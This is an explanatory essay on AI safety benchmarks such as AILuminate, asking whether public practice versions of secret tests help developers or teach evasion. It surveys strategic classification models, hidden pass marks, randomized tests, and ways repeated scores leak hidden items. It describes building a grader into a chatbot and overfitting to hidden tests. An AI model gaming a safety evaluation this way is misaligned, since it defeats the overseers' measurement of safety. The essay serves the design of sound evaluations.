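# Public Versions of Secret Safety Checks: Do They Help Honest Developers or Teach Evasion?

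## What a public version of a secret safety check is

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how safely chatbots respond to requests for dangerous or illegal content. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, developers can test their chatbots with practice prompts and an open-source grader, but the official grade comes from 12,000 secret prompts and a secret grader. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the grader stays secret because a developer could otherwise build it into the chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't completely safe.

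Similar arrangements exist outside AI. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam for American universities, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications of what the exam covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see, and publishes its protocols and results. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss both as models for AI testing. Developers want to know roughly what will pass before they submit anything, but the more they know, the easier it is to build for the test and neglect what it is meant to measure.

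### Terms

A *gate* is any test or filter that a product, file, web page or message must pass before somebody releases it, ranks it or shows it to users. A benchmark becomes a gate when people base decisions on its grade. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's single overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release or buy a system. The *private gate* is the version used to make the decision, and its operator keeps the test items, the rules or the model behind it secret. A *public version* is anything published that lets outsiders predict the private gate's decision. The prediction is never perfect, and the cases where the two disagree make up *the gap*.

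Secret test items form a *held-out set*: developers never see them, so a model should not have learned the answers. If the items or close copies of them get into a model's training data, this is called *contamination*, and a high score may then reflect memory. Keeping a set held out is hard because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send its owner every question, as Truong and colleagues point out. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes one way to avoid this. Outside testers ran secret prompts on a Google model inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the model's weights.

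A *guard model* labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. Companies use guard models as filters in their products, and benchmark operators use them as graders.

*Gaming* means changing a product so that its measured result improves while the quality the gate exists to protect does not. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) draw a similar distinction for people who face automated decisions about loans or jobs. They say an applicant games the system by appearing more eligible than they are. Becoming better qualified is not gaming, and neither is adapting an application to undo an unjustified rejection, which they call error correction. In one of their examples, a charity wants employees devoted to community service and screens for volunteering. Almost anyone could meet a requirement of a single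 ten-hour stint, but hardly anyone who did not care about the work would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, so the charity could print the stricter requirement in its job advertisement without much risk.

An *honest developer* wants its product to meet the gate's purpose and uses the public version to find out whether it does. An honest developer can still end up gaming, because gaming is defined only by results, not by the developer's aims. For example, a team may train in good faith on every weakness that the practice prompts expose, and end up with a product that does well on practice prompts but on little else.

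*Conservative* can describe two unrelated properties of a public version. It can mean strict, as when Ghosh and colleagues describe adjusting a grader's threshold to make its safety verdicts more or less conservative. It can also mean cautious about disclosure, as when an operator releases only a general description. A company that released the complete code of a very strict filter would be conservative only in the first sense. From here on, the word means strict. A conservative public version is stricter than the private gate, so what passes the public version should also pass the private one.

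### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that 1,000 products go through a conservative public version and then through the private gate, with these (invented) results:

| | Pass the private gate | Fail the private gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the public version | 830 | 10 | 840 |
| Fail the public version | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The gap is 80 products, or 8%. Ten of them are *false passes*, which pass the public version but fail the private gate. The other 70 are *false fails*, which fail the public version but would pass the private gate. An operator who makes the public version conservative accepts more false fails in order to have fewer false passes. A pass on the public version is therefore much more reliable than a fail, because only 1.2% of the products that pass it go on to fail the private gate, while 44% of those that fail it would pass.

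The developers of the 830 products that pass both tests spend effort on checking. The 90 products that fail both are the best reason to publish anything, because their developers learn of the fault before submission, while it is still cheap to fix, and the operator has fewer failing products to process.

A false pass on the public check first hurts the developer, who submits with unwarranted confidence and is rejected late, perhaps after announcing a launch date. Users are not harmed as long as the secret check catches the problem. They can be harmed when someone treats the public result as good enough, such as a customer who accepts a practice score or a firm that never submits to the official test. MLCommons does not let developers publish practice results under its name.

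False fails are less visible. A developer who believes the result will spend money changing a product that needed no change, and may make it worse. If a chatbot fails for answering an innocent medical question, the quickest fix is to make it refuse all such questions, which leaves users who had good reason to ask without an answer. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when a test wrongly rejects many cases and wrongly admits few, disclosure could correct many unjustified rejections. They add that the same pattern makes an operator's worries about gaming more believable, since the operator has evidently tried to avoid admitting the wrong cases.

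The table compares results on the public and private tests, and the private test can be wrong too. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's secret grader to mark as few unsafe answers as possible as safe, and they report that it therefore marks many safe answers as unsafe. A product can therefore fail both tests without being dangerous, or pass both and still do harm.

### Why the rates do not last

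If an operator measures these rates on the day the public version is published, none of the products measured were built with it in mind. Developers then revise their products, mostly the ones that failed. Suppose the developers of the 90 products that fail both tests keep revising them until they pass the public version, and nothing else changes. If they all fix the underlying fault, 920 products pass both tests and the false passes stay at 10, about 1% of all public passes. If they all change only what the public version detects, the false passes rise to 100, or nearly 11%. Someone who sees only the public results can't distinguish these outcomes, because 930 products pass in both cases.

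Where a real population of products would fall between those extremes depends on the test. Cofone and Strandburg name four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can seriously add to gaming:

1. The test is a loose enough stand-in for what the operator really cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns features that the people under test can change.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost.
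4. The change improves the result without improving, or more accurately reflecting, the underlying quality.

They expect a very accurate test to usually be hard to game, because its accuracy usually depends on a causal link that is difficult to fake. The exception is a test whose accuracy depends on an arrangement its subjects control. For example, police who know a gang's hideout can identify members reliably until the gang learns that the police know and meets somewhere else.

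Software probably meets the second and third conditions more easily than people do. A loan applicant cannot change their age, but a developer can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions and check the effect against the public version the same day.

Keeping the individual test items secret does not remove the problem. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer who knows which kinds of task a benchmark covers has an incentive to train for those and neglect the rest, even if no questions leak. A false-pass rate measured before developers start training this way is a poor guide to the rate afterward.

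### What an operator can publish

In their work on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring. The design is the account of what the benchmark measures, with evidence that its scores support that interpretation. They recommend keeping the content secret and publishing the design. In practice, operators publish parts of both, in roughly five forms.

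- From written rules, developers learn what the operator is looking for. AILuminate's rules, for example, define 12 categories of hazard. Borderline cases stay open, and two careful readers may apply the same rule differently.
- Sample items reveal the format, the difficulty and the mix of topics. MLCommons has released 1,200 practice prompts to everyone, and designs its practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent in coverage. A developer can thus estimate the official result, and also knows what the hidden prompts resemble, without having seen one of them.
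- A coarse score reduces the private gate's findings to a few steps. AILuminate has five grades; by the scale that MLCommons publishes, "Good" covers anything from half to one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system gives. The developer learns where the product stands, though not which answers went wrong. Toolbar PageRank, Google's public score for web pages, was also of this type.
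- With a stand-in model, often an open guard model, developers get a complete decision procedure that they can run on their own machines as often as they like, unobserved. They can learn everything about the stand-in. How much they learn about the private gate depends on how closely the two agree.
- Trial submissions go to the real gate, or to a working part of it, and the developer sees true verdicts on inputs of their own choosing. No other form reveals as much per question, but the operator can count, limit and inspect the submissions. VirusTotal, a website that shows how many antivirus programs judge an uploaded file, offers something close to this.

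An operator can also publish how often the public version is wrong, as in the table of 1,000 products. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing error rates raises no legitimate concern about gaming, and that they should be the first thing an operator discloses. Error rates alone are not a public version, because they don't let anyone predict a particular decision, but they should change how an honest developer uses one. A developer who knows that 70 of 160 failures are false will look for a second opinion before rebuilding the product. The operator can also withhold some details from developers but share them with a restricted audience, such as an oversight body.

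### The two rival claims

Supporters of public versions claim that developers mostly use them to find and fix real faults, and that the resulting gaming is tolerable. Cofone and Strandburg made an early case for this view in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), arguing that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. Their later article adds that operators are likely to exaggerate the danger, because disclosure exposes them to scrutiny, liability and competition while most of the benefits go to others. The view also has theoretical support. In the model in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a firm can gain from revealing its algorithm even when one of the features it relies on is very easy to fake.

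According to the evasion claim, developers mostly learn the test, so their public results improve while their products do not, and users trust a pass that no longer means much. MLCommons says it keeps its official prompts private because developers could game the benchmark by training on them. It still releases practice prompts, though it discourages developers from training on them, so its policy rests partly on the evasion claim and partly on the claim that public versions help honest developers.

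The Federal Reserve Board (2025) proposed disclosing more about the models behind its stress tests, which help determine how much capital large American banks must hold. According to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*, the banking industry celebrated the prospect of more transparency, but critics feared that banks would game the tests.

The public pass rate should rise whether the public version helps honest developers or teaches evasion, so a rise can't show which is happening. If it helps honest developers, products revised using the public version should improve by a similar margin on the secret check. They should also improve on measures nobody could have prepared for, such as newly written test items or records of harm in use. If it teaches evasion, results on the secret check should fall further behind the public results with each round of revision, and failures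 should be concentrated in whatever the public version leaves out.

The gap between public and secret results at a single moment is weak evidence for or against gaming. A large gap may exist only because the practice items were easier from the start, so growth in the gap after publication is stronger evidence of gaming. A small gap doesn't rule gaming out, because the public version may be so similar to the secret check that the same trick works on both, and then only an independent measure of quality will reveal it. Better results on the secret check support the claim that the public version helps developers, but only to the extent that developers without it improved less over the same period.

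## What formal models say about revealing part of a gate

Both claims rest on a guess about how people respond when they learn something about a test they have to pass. Computer scientists model such responses mathematically in a framework called *strategic classification*. A gatekeeper commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and the applicants can spend resources to change whatever the rule measures. These models don't measure how often real developers game a test, but they can show what the answer depends on, and much of it depends on how strict the gatekeeper's rule was to begin with.

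### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Its example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in the family home, because that number correlates with success in class. Parents who learn the rule can buy books that nobody will read.

Let *x* stand for an applicant's original features and *x′* for the features that the gate sees after any changes. The truth about the applicant is *h(x)*, which is +1 for a qualified applicant and −1 for an unqualified one. The gate's verdict is *f(x′)*, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of the change. The two sides then have these payoffs:

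- Applicant: *f(x′) − c(x, x′)*
- Gatekeeper: the probability that *f(x′) = h(x)* for a randomly drawn applicant

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so an applicant whom the rule would reject looks for the lowest-cost change that would reverse the verdict and makes it only if it costs less than 2. The gatekeeper wants verdicts that match whether applicants were qualified before they changed anything. The model therefore counts every change as gaming, and an unqualified pupil who read the new books and learned from them would still count as unqualified.

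The gatekeeper moves first and knows applicants' costs, so it can predict their response and choose a stricter rule to compensate. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that each state has a fixed value and the cost of moving up from one state to another is the difference between their values. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little.

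### An exam with a hidden pass mark

An invented exam shows what happens when the gatekeeper keeps the rule secret. Passing is worth 1 and failing 0. Each point that an applicant adds by cramming costs 1/20 and leaves their real ability unchanged. The truly qualified are those who would score 60 or more without cramming. Nobody will pay more than 1 for a pass, so nobody will climb more than 20 points. (Applicants for whom cramming exactly breaks even do it.)

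Suppose the pass mark is 80, applicants think a certain pass is worth the effort of gaining up to 20 points, and those who start at 60 or more are qualified. If the examiner announces the mark, all the qualified applicants pass, improving to 80 if they need to, and no one else does. Now suppose the examiner keeps the mark secret and applicants think 80 and 100 equally likely. A half chance of passing is worth the effort of gaining only 10 points. An applicant who starts at 65 needs 15 to reach 80, and so gives up. So does everyone else from 60 up to 70, and they all fail although they are qualified. Applicants who start between 90 and 100 work their way up to 100, although they would have passed anyway.

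With a pass mark of 60, the effect reverses. If the examiner announces the mark, everyone from 40 upward passes, including the unqualified applicants between 40 and 60. If applicants instead think 60 and 80 are equally likely, those between 40 and 50 no longer find it worthwhile to raise their scores, and only applicants from 50 upward pass.

If starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the mistakes are as follows:

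| Real mark | What applicants believe | Who passes | Mistakes per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | The mark is 80 | Those from 60 | None |
| 80 | 80 or 100, equally likely | Those from 70 | 10 qualified applicants fail |
| 60 | The mark is 60 | Those from 40 | 20 unqualified applicants pass |
| 60 | 60 or 80, equally likely | Those from 50 | 10 unqualified applicants pass |

These are errors of the gate itself, measured against the truth, and not false passes or false fails.

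Whether disclosure helps or harms thus depends on whether the mark already allows for gaming. A mark of 80 is 20 points above the true standard, and 20 points is the most that anyone will raise their score by cramming. This mark works only if qualified applicants know they have to reach it, so secrecy defeats it. A mark of 60 doesn't allow for gaming, and secrecy then crudely substitutes for a higher mark. An examiner who could choose both the mark and whether to announce it would do best to announce a mark of 80. Even then, half of the qualified applicants would have to cram for points that don't reflect their ability, and the average qualified applicant would put in effort worth a quarter of the value of a pass.

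### What secrecy costs

Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defense because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. They left open the possibility that a gatekeeper needs secrecy to get good results on some problems.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the gate's error rate when applicants respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. In the exam above, the price is 10 percentage points for the mark of 80 and minus 10 for the mark of 60.

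Ghalme and colleagues model a firm that already uses a rule designed to withstand gaming and keeps it secret in the hope of extra protection. Each applicant sees some past decisions and infers the rule from them. Small errors in that guess can have large effects, because applicants who change their features go only as far as they think they must. They bunch together at the boundary they have inferred, and if it is slightly too low, they all fall just short of the real one. Ghalme and colleagues proved that, in this setting, everyone whose outcome depends on disclosure would pass if the firm published its rule and fails if it does not. If that group's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate, secrecy is certain to increase the firm's errors, an effect the paper calls the price of opacity.

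They then simulated applicants' responses on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The loss from secrecy was about 9 percentage points when each applicant could observe only a few past decisions, and still about 4 when each could observe 4,096. With few observations, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the borrowers whom the site's own risk scores marked as good and whom the rule would have approved if disclosed. One simulated borrower would have got a loan by doing nothing, but misread the rule from other users' rejections, changed the application and was rejected.

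These results count against secrecy only for gates whose operators have already raised the threshold to allow for gaming. Ghalme and colleagues point out that secrecy can also reduce errors. An operator who didn't consider gaming when setting its threshold can't use their loan figures as a reason to publish it.

Operators also revise their rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a gatekeeper who does so as applicants arrive one by one. When the current rule is secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as students look up last year's cutoff. Hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by either 1/(1 − γ) or *k*, depending on the circumstances. Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember old rules (at γ = 0.9 the first factor is 10),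 and *k* is the largest number of different starting points from which applicants can end up looking the same. The gatekeeper sees applicants only after they have changed, so it learns less from each mistake if they were responding to an outdated rule. The result concerns worst cases and assumes that some rule would make no mistakes once applicants responded to it, which few safety testers could count on.

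### Publishing part of the truth

Most operators publish something between everything and nothing. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, modeled this middle ground. Applicants start with a probability for each rule that the gatekeeper might be using. The gatekeeper can publish any list of rules, as long as the true one is on it. Applicants then cross out the rules that are not on the list, keep the relative odds of the rest, and maximize

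Pr[*x′* passes, given the list] − *c(x, x′)*.

For tests with a single score and a pass mark at or above the true standard, Cohen and colleagues proved that full disclosure always minimizes wrongful rejections, and that silence never produces more wrongful admissions than full disclosure does. Both results hold whatever applicants believed beforehand. A tester who fears approving one dangerous product more than rejecting several safe ones therefore has a legitimate reason to say little, although developers of safe products may then be rejected more often.

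They also give examples in which the gate becomes far more accurate when it publishes less than the full rule. In one, scores run from 0 to 2, applicants are qualified at 1.9 or more, and the pass mark is 2. Raising a score by a full point takes exactly as much effort as a pass is worth. If the gatekeeper announces the mark, everyone who starts at 1 or more gets in, and the gate judges 55% of applicants correctly. If the gatekeeper says only that the mark is 1.8 or 2, and applicants give 1.8 a probability of 90%, unqualified applicants raise their scores to 1.8 at most and fail, so accuracy rises to 100%. But applicants in this example already believed the mark was one of those two, so announcing nothing would have worked just as well.

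A later example does show a difference between partial disclosure and silence. Rescaled to an exam marked out of 100, it has an unqualified applicant who starts at 0 and a qualified one who starts at 40. Gaining each point takes effort equal to 1/100 of the value of passing. The pass mark is 50, but both applicants believe there is a 70% chance that it is 70, a 20% chance that it is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 50. If the examiner reveals the pass mark, the unqualified applicant works up to 50 and passes. If the examiner says nothing, the unqualified applicant works up to 70 and also passes. If the examiner says that the pass mark is either 10 or 50, the unqualified applicant now thinks 10 is twice as likely as 50, stops at 10 and fails, while the qualified applicant works up to 50 and passes.

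The announcement is true, but it works by encouraging a false belief. Applicants in the model never wonder why the examiner mentioned 10, and any who did would see through the announcement. Developers of commercial AI systems surely would wonder, at least after being disappointed once.

Announcing a range relies less on deception. Cohen and colleagues worked out what happens when applicants consider every mark in the announced range equally likely. In the units of the first exam, if the range is 20 points wide or more, nobody crams, because an extra point never raises the chance of passing enough to be worth the effort. If the range is narrower, everyone who starts within 20 points of the top crams enough to reach it. Suppose the real pass mark is 70. If the examiner announces it exactly, everyone who starts at 50 or above passes. If the examiner instead says "between 65 and 80", applicants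 who start at 60 or above raise their scores to 80 and the others stay where they are, so all the qualified applicants pass and nobody else does.

Applicants treat the top of the range as the pass mark. This is the best formal argument for a conservative public version, because developers prepare for the stricter standard, and those who could have gamed the real standard but not the stricter one give up. The drawback is that qualified applicants work to reach 80 when 70 would have been enough. The argument also depends on applicants being unable to find out the real mark in some other way.

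How well such an announcement works also depends on how much risk applicants will take. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume very cautious applicants, who change something only if it guarantees a pass under every rule on the list. In the earlier exam example with a real mark of 60 and an announcement of "60 or 80", applicants who weigh the odds pass if they start at 50 or above. Cautious applicants prepare for 80 or not at all, so only those who start at 60 or above pass, and these are exactly the qualified ones. But caution makes the result worse when the real mark is 80 and the announcement is "80 or 100". Every cautious applicant who starts below 80 then gives up, and 20 qualified applicants in 100 fail instead of 10.

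Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the pass mark from cautious applicants has the same effect as making changes harder for them. It can discourage gaming, but it can't make the gate more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed. Uncertainty about the criteria can raise accuracy above that level. In their example, a firm announces that interviews will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are already good at both are prepared either way, while those who know only one subject must learn the other or risk being tested on it. On artificial data built to show the effect, a single disclosed rule designed with gaming in mind was right 88.4% of the time. Naming two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and naming three raised it to 99.2%.

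Too much ambiguity can make the gate less accurate. Each rule added to the list shrinks the set of changes that guarantee a pass, and beyond some point this discourages more applicants who are qualified than applicants who are not. Hikri and Rosenfeld usually found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate amount of ambiguity. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for fairness. When applicants take a blurred picture of the rule at face value, the differences between groups can be smallest if the gatekeeper reveals an intermediate amount of information.

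### Random rules and hidden weights

Keeping a fixed rule secret becomes less useful as people discover the rule. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose a gate that doesn't rely on this kind of secrecy. The gatekeeper publishes several rules and the probability of using each, then makes a new random draw for each applicant. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because using one rule with probability 1 is itself a mixture.

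A mixture can also do strictly better than a single rule, as two of the paper's artificial examples show. In one, a group of unqualified applicants sits between two groups of qualified ones, and a rule can accept only those on one side of a line. The unqualified applicants can move to either side but can't be on both, so choosing between two rules by coin toss catches each of them half the time. The error rate falls from 61% to 50%, which is still too high for a usable gate. In the other example, many unqualified applicants would make changes to be certain of passing but not for half a chance of it, and the error rate falls from 43% to 34%. On three real datasets with simulated gaming, a mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree when changes were neither very easy nor very hard to make. Mixing more than two added little.

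Geary and Gouk also compared random rules with secret ones. A fixed secret rule could do better than a random mixture as long as every applicant acted alone. Once applicants pooled a few observations, the secret rule lost its advantage, while the mixture kept its own. For a safety test, this supports publishing the set of possible tests and keeping only the choice of test unpredictable. The awkward consequence is that two identical products can receive different verdicts.

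Economists studying pay and incentives reached a related conclusion. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers an employer who rewards a worker on several measures and hides how much each one counts. As Truong and colleagues summarize the argument in their paper on private benchmarks, the employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, and the worker responds by spreading effort across the measures. This can be better than any open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which measures come easily to the worker. Both conditions matter because a worker indifferent to risk would respond to the average of the two sets of weights, and an employer who knew which measures came easily could correct for that openly.

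The second condition fits AI developers well, since they know better than any tester which faults in their products are easy to fix. The first is less certain to apply. A company has reason to avoid risk if its product launch depends on one grade, but much less reason if it can resubmit next month.

### When preparation is real improvement

So far, the applicants' efforts have changed only their scores. Suppose instead that the points they gain reflect real learning, and that anyone who reaches 60 is qualified. If the pass mark is 60 and it is announced, everyone who starts between 40 and 60 reaches it, and all of these applicants, 20 in every 100, deserve to pass. If it is kept secret and applicants think 60 and 80 are equally likely, those who start between 40 and 50 give up and remain unqualified. Each policy passes the same people as before, but disclosure is now the better policy, when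 it had been the worst in the table.

Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues studied a setting closer to this one in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2022). Ghalme and colleagues, who worked on the same problem independently, say they wanted to encourage genuine effort rather than resist gaming. In the setting, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the gatekeeper keeps a scoring rule secret and applicants infer it from other people's scores, often those of people similar to themselves. Groups whose examples are less useful end up with worse outcomes for that reason alone. Truong and colleagues read most of this literature as favoring some secrecy, but they cite the same paper when they concede that the case for transparency depends on whether people game or improve.

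Strategic classification in its basic form assumes that developers game the check rather than improve, which is the point the rival claims dispute. A proof that secrecy helps under that assumption therefore gives the evasion claim no independent support. Results in favor of disclosure are stronger evidence because the assumption favors secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could do harm even when every change was gaming.

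### Tests that cover only some of what matters

Another model, from Truong and colleagues' *Strategic Evaluation*, assumes that developers really do get better at whatever a test covers, so the danger lies in what the test leaves out. The tester wants models to do well across all tasks that matter to society, each weighted by its importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The tester first publishes a scoring method and a procedure for choosing the test tasks. The developer then builds a model, and the tester runs the test on it.

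Truong and colleagues proved that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the model that is best for society if the tester doesn't know every task. In their proof, a missing task matters more than all the known ones together, and a model that excels at it does not get the top score on the published set. The developer therefore has no incentive to build that model. This result means only that any such test can fail, and how much harm results depends on which tasks are missing.

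Their remedy is to draw a single task at random from a hidden collection and grade the model on that task alone. A developer who can't predict the draw does best by maximizing its average performance, weighted by its beliefs about what the collection contains. For one round of testing, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

4*B*·TV.

*B* is the largest possible difference between any two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the true importance of the tasks. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between belief and importance for each task, and runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap.

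The bound is informative only when TV is below 1/4. Society's loss is an average of differences on single tasks, none of which exceeds *B*, so the loss can't exceed *B* either, and the formula already gives *B* when TV is 1/4. Beliefs don't have to be very wrong to reach that point. Suppose that four kinds of task each deserve 25% of the weight, and a developer expects the test to give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. TV is then 0.2, and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 80% of *B*. If the developer instead expects 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, TV is 0.05 and the loss is at most 20% of *B*.

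The bound depends on the developer's beliefs about the hidden collection, not its actual contents. The ideal case is a developer who knows every task that matters and believes the tester knows them all too. If the developer correctly suspects the tester knows only a few, it will train for those few, and secrecy will achieve little. Hidden tests therefore work best for testers with a reputation for thoroughness, deserved or not. That reputation may not last, because a grade based on one task is too noisy for most purposes, and each additional task the tester reveals teaches the developer something for the next round.

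Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The tasks depended on eight underlying skills, and the tester knew only tasks that used four of them. Publishing more of those tasks did not help, because they all used the same four skills. Under the random test, a simulated developer came close to the best result for society if it knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks to practice on, but not if it knew of only a few skills.

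*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader simulation with more mixed results, in which language models played some of the strategic actors in a market with developers, users, funders and regulators. Moving from public benchmarks to private held-out sets narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks. It widened the gap on a few, depending on which abilities the held-out items gave more credit for, so secrecy can't correct a test that rewards the wrong things.

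### Where real developers break the assumptions

Most of these models assume that gaining points takes every applicant the same effort and that the gatekeeper knows how much. In the exam, an announced mark of 80 works because nobody will gain more than 20 points. An applicant who can gain points with half the usual effort will gain 40, and so can get in with a starting score of 40. AI developers probably differ by much more than a factor of two in what it costs them to retrain a model, and the cost changes as their tools improve. A tester who sets a threshold to allow for typical gaming will therefore be too lenient with the richest developers and too harsh on the poorest.

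Most of the models also measure success in a way that suits safety gates poorly. They count the share of correct decisions, so one wrongful admission weighs as much as one wrongful rejection. The consequences of these errors can differ enormously for a safety gate, so Cohen and colleagues' separate results on each kind of error are more useful than their results on accuracy.

A deeper problem is that the exam candidates know their own starting scores and are uncertain only about the pass mark. Applicants in the classification models above may likewise not know the rule, but they always know their own features. Honest developers often know the safety policy well but don't know how frequently their chatbots break it. The models leave out what these developers gain by finding out. They also leave out the developers' motives, since the applicants in the models care only about passing with as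 little effort as possible. For both reasons, the models probably understate the value of disclosure.

Other departures from the assumptions favor the evasion claim. Developers can share information, which was enough to defeat the fixed secret rule in Geary and Gouk's experiments. They also need not be cautious. The argument for a conservative public version is strongest if developers prepare for the strictest standard that the announcement allows, which they do when failure has serious consequences. If a failed submission means only a fee and a few weeks' delay, a developer does better to aim low and see the grade. Most of the results above allow each applicant a single attempt, but a developer who can resubmit learns something about the private gate from each grade.

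## How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

A test can stop being secret even if no question leaks, because every score reveals a little about the questions. Suppose a chatbot would answer 80% of all relevant questions well, and a secret test contains 1,000 of them. By chance, its score will typically differ from 80% by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). Now suppose the developer submits 27 versions that are equally good overall but go wrong on different questions. On average, the best of the 27 will score about two standard errors too high, or roughly 82.5%. On 1,000 new questions, it would fall back to about 80%. The developer has found the version that happens to suit the test's questions, and if later versions build on it, these chance gains accumulate.

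Machine learning researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*. It counts as gaming even when the developer is honest, and any developer who keeps what scores well and drops what scores badly will do some of it.

Repeated testing can also teach a developer which kinds of question the test favors, and remedies for overfitting to particular items don't help with that.

### Withholding part of the score

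One way to protect the items is to return less information about each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a *reusable holdout*, a held-out set that an analyst can consult many times. The analyst works freely on a separate training set and uses the holdout only to check whether a result from the training set holds up. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares the result on the two sets. If they are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation, which is a single bit. If they are not, the analyst has overfitted and receives the holdout result with calibrated random noise added. For a holdout of *n* items, the number of questions that Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with *n*, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than *n*².

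This does little harm to an honest developer, because a developer whose results hold up mainly needs confirmation of that. But it works only if the developer has a training set from the same source as the hidden items.

A counting argument in the same paper helps explain why short answers are safer. Ten yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer who reacts to them can end up with at most 1,024 different products. If the test has a tiny chance of badly misjudging any one product, its chance of badly misjudging the product the developer builds is at most 1,024 times as large. Ten four-digit scores have 10⁴⁰ possible combinations, which is too many for the argument to guarantee anything.

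Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to machine learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Their algorithm publishes a new, rounded score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point and a previous best of 80%, entries that score 80.6% and 60% both receive "80%". The displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits.

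Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true quality of the best entry so far. For *k* entries and *n* test items, they proved that the Ladder very probably keeps this error below a constant times the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. No method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times the square root of log(*k*)/*n*. If the organizer instead displays every score in the usual way, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the square root of *k*. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies that error by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by less than 30%.

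The Ladder needs a large test, since halving its error bound takes about eight times as many items. It also assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Honest developers lose more feedback than they do under Thresholdout, because the score they see stays the same even after a change that does serious damage.

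Both methods guarantee only that reported results will hold up on new items from the same source. Neither would flag a product built narrowly for that source, because its score would be accurate for those items.

### When each round shows some of the tasks

Truong and colleagues address narrow specialization of this sort in *Strategic Evaluation*. In their one-round model, grading on a single secretly drawn task gives the developer a reason to prepare broadly. In the repeated version, the tester draws several tasks in each round, averages the results, and lets the developer see afterward which tasks they were. That reveals more than a score alone would. After some number of rounds, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

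4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|).

- *B* is the largest possible difference between any two models on any one task.
- *k* is the number of tasks that the tester draws in each round.
- *t* is the number of rounds so far, so *kt* is the number of tasks shown, counting repeats.
- |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter to society, including any that the tester doesn't know.

The formula follows from the one-round bound, which is 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of the tasks. The developer starts with correct beliefs, and the model gives them the same weight as |*F*| observations. Once the developer has seen *kt* tasks, what it saw makes up a share *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|) of its beliefs. At worst that whole share is misleading, so the distance is at most that share.

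Suppose that 1,000 tasks matter and the tester shows 10 per round. The limit on the loss is about 0.04*B* after one round and 0.36*B* after ten. No loss can exceed *B*, so the formula gives no useful limit once it reaches *B*. This happens when the number of tasks shown reaches a third of the total, which in this example is in the 34th round.

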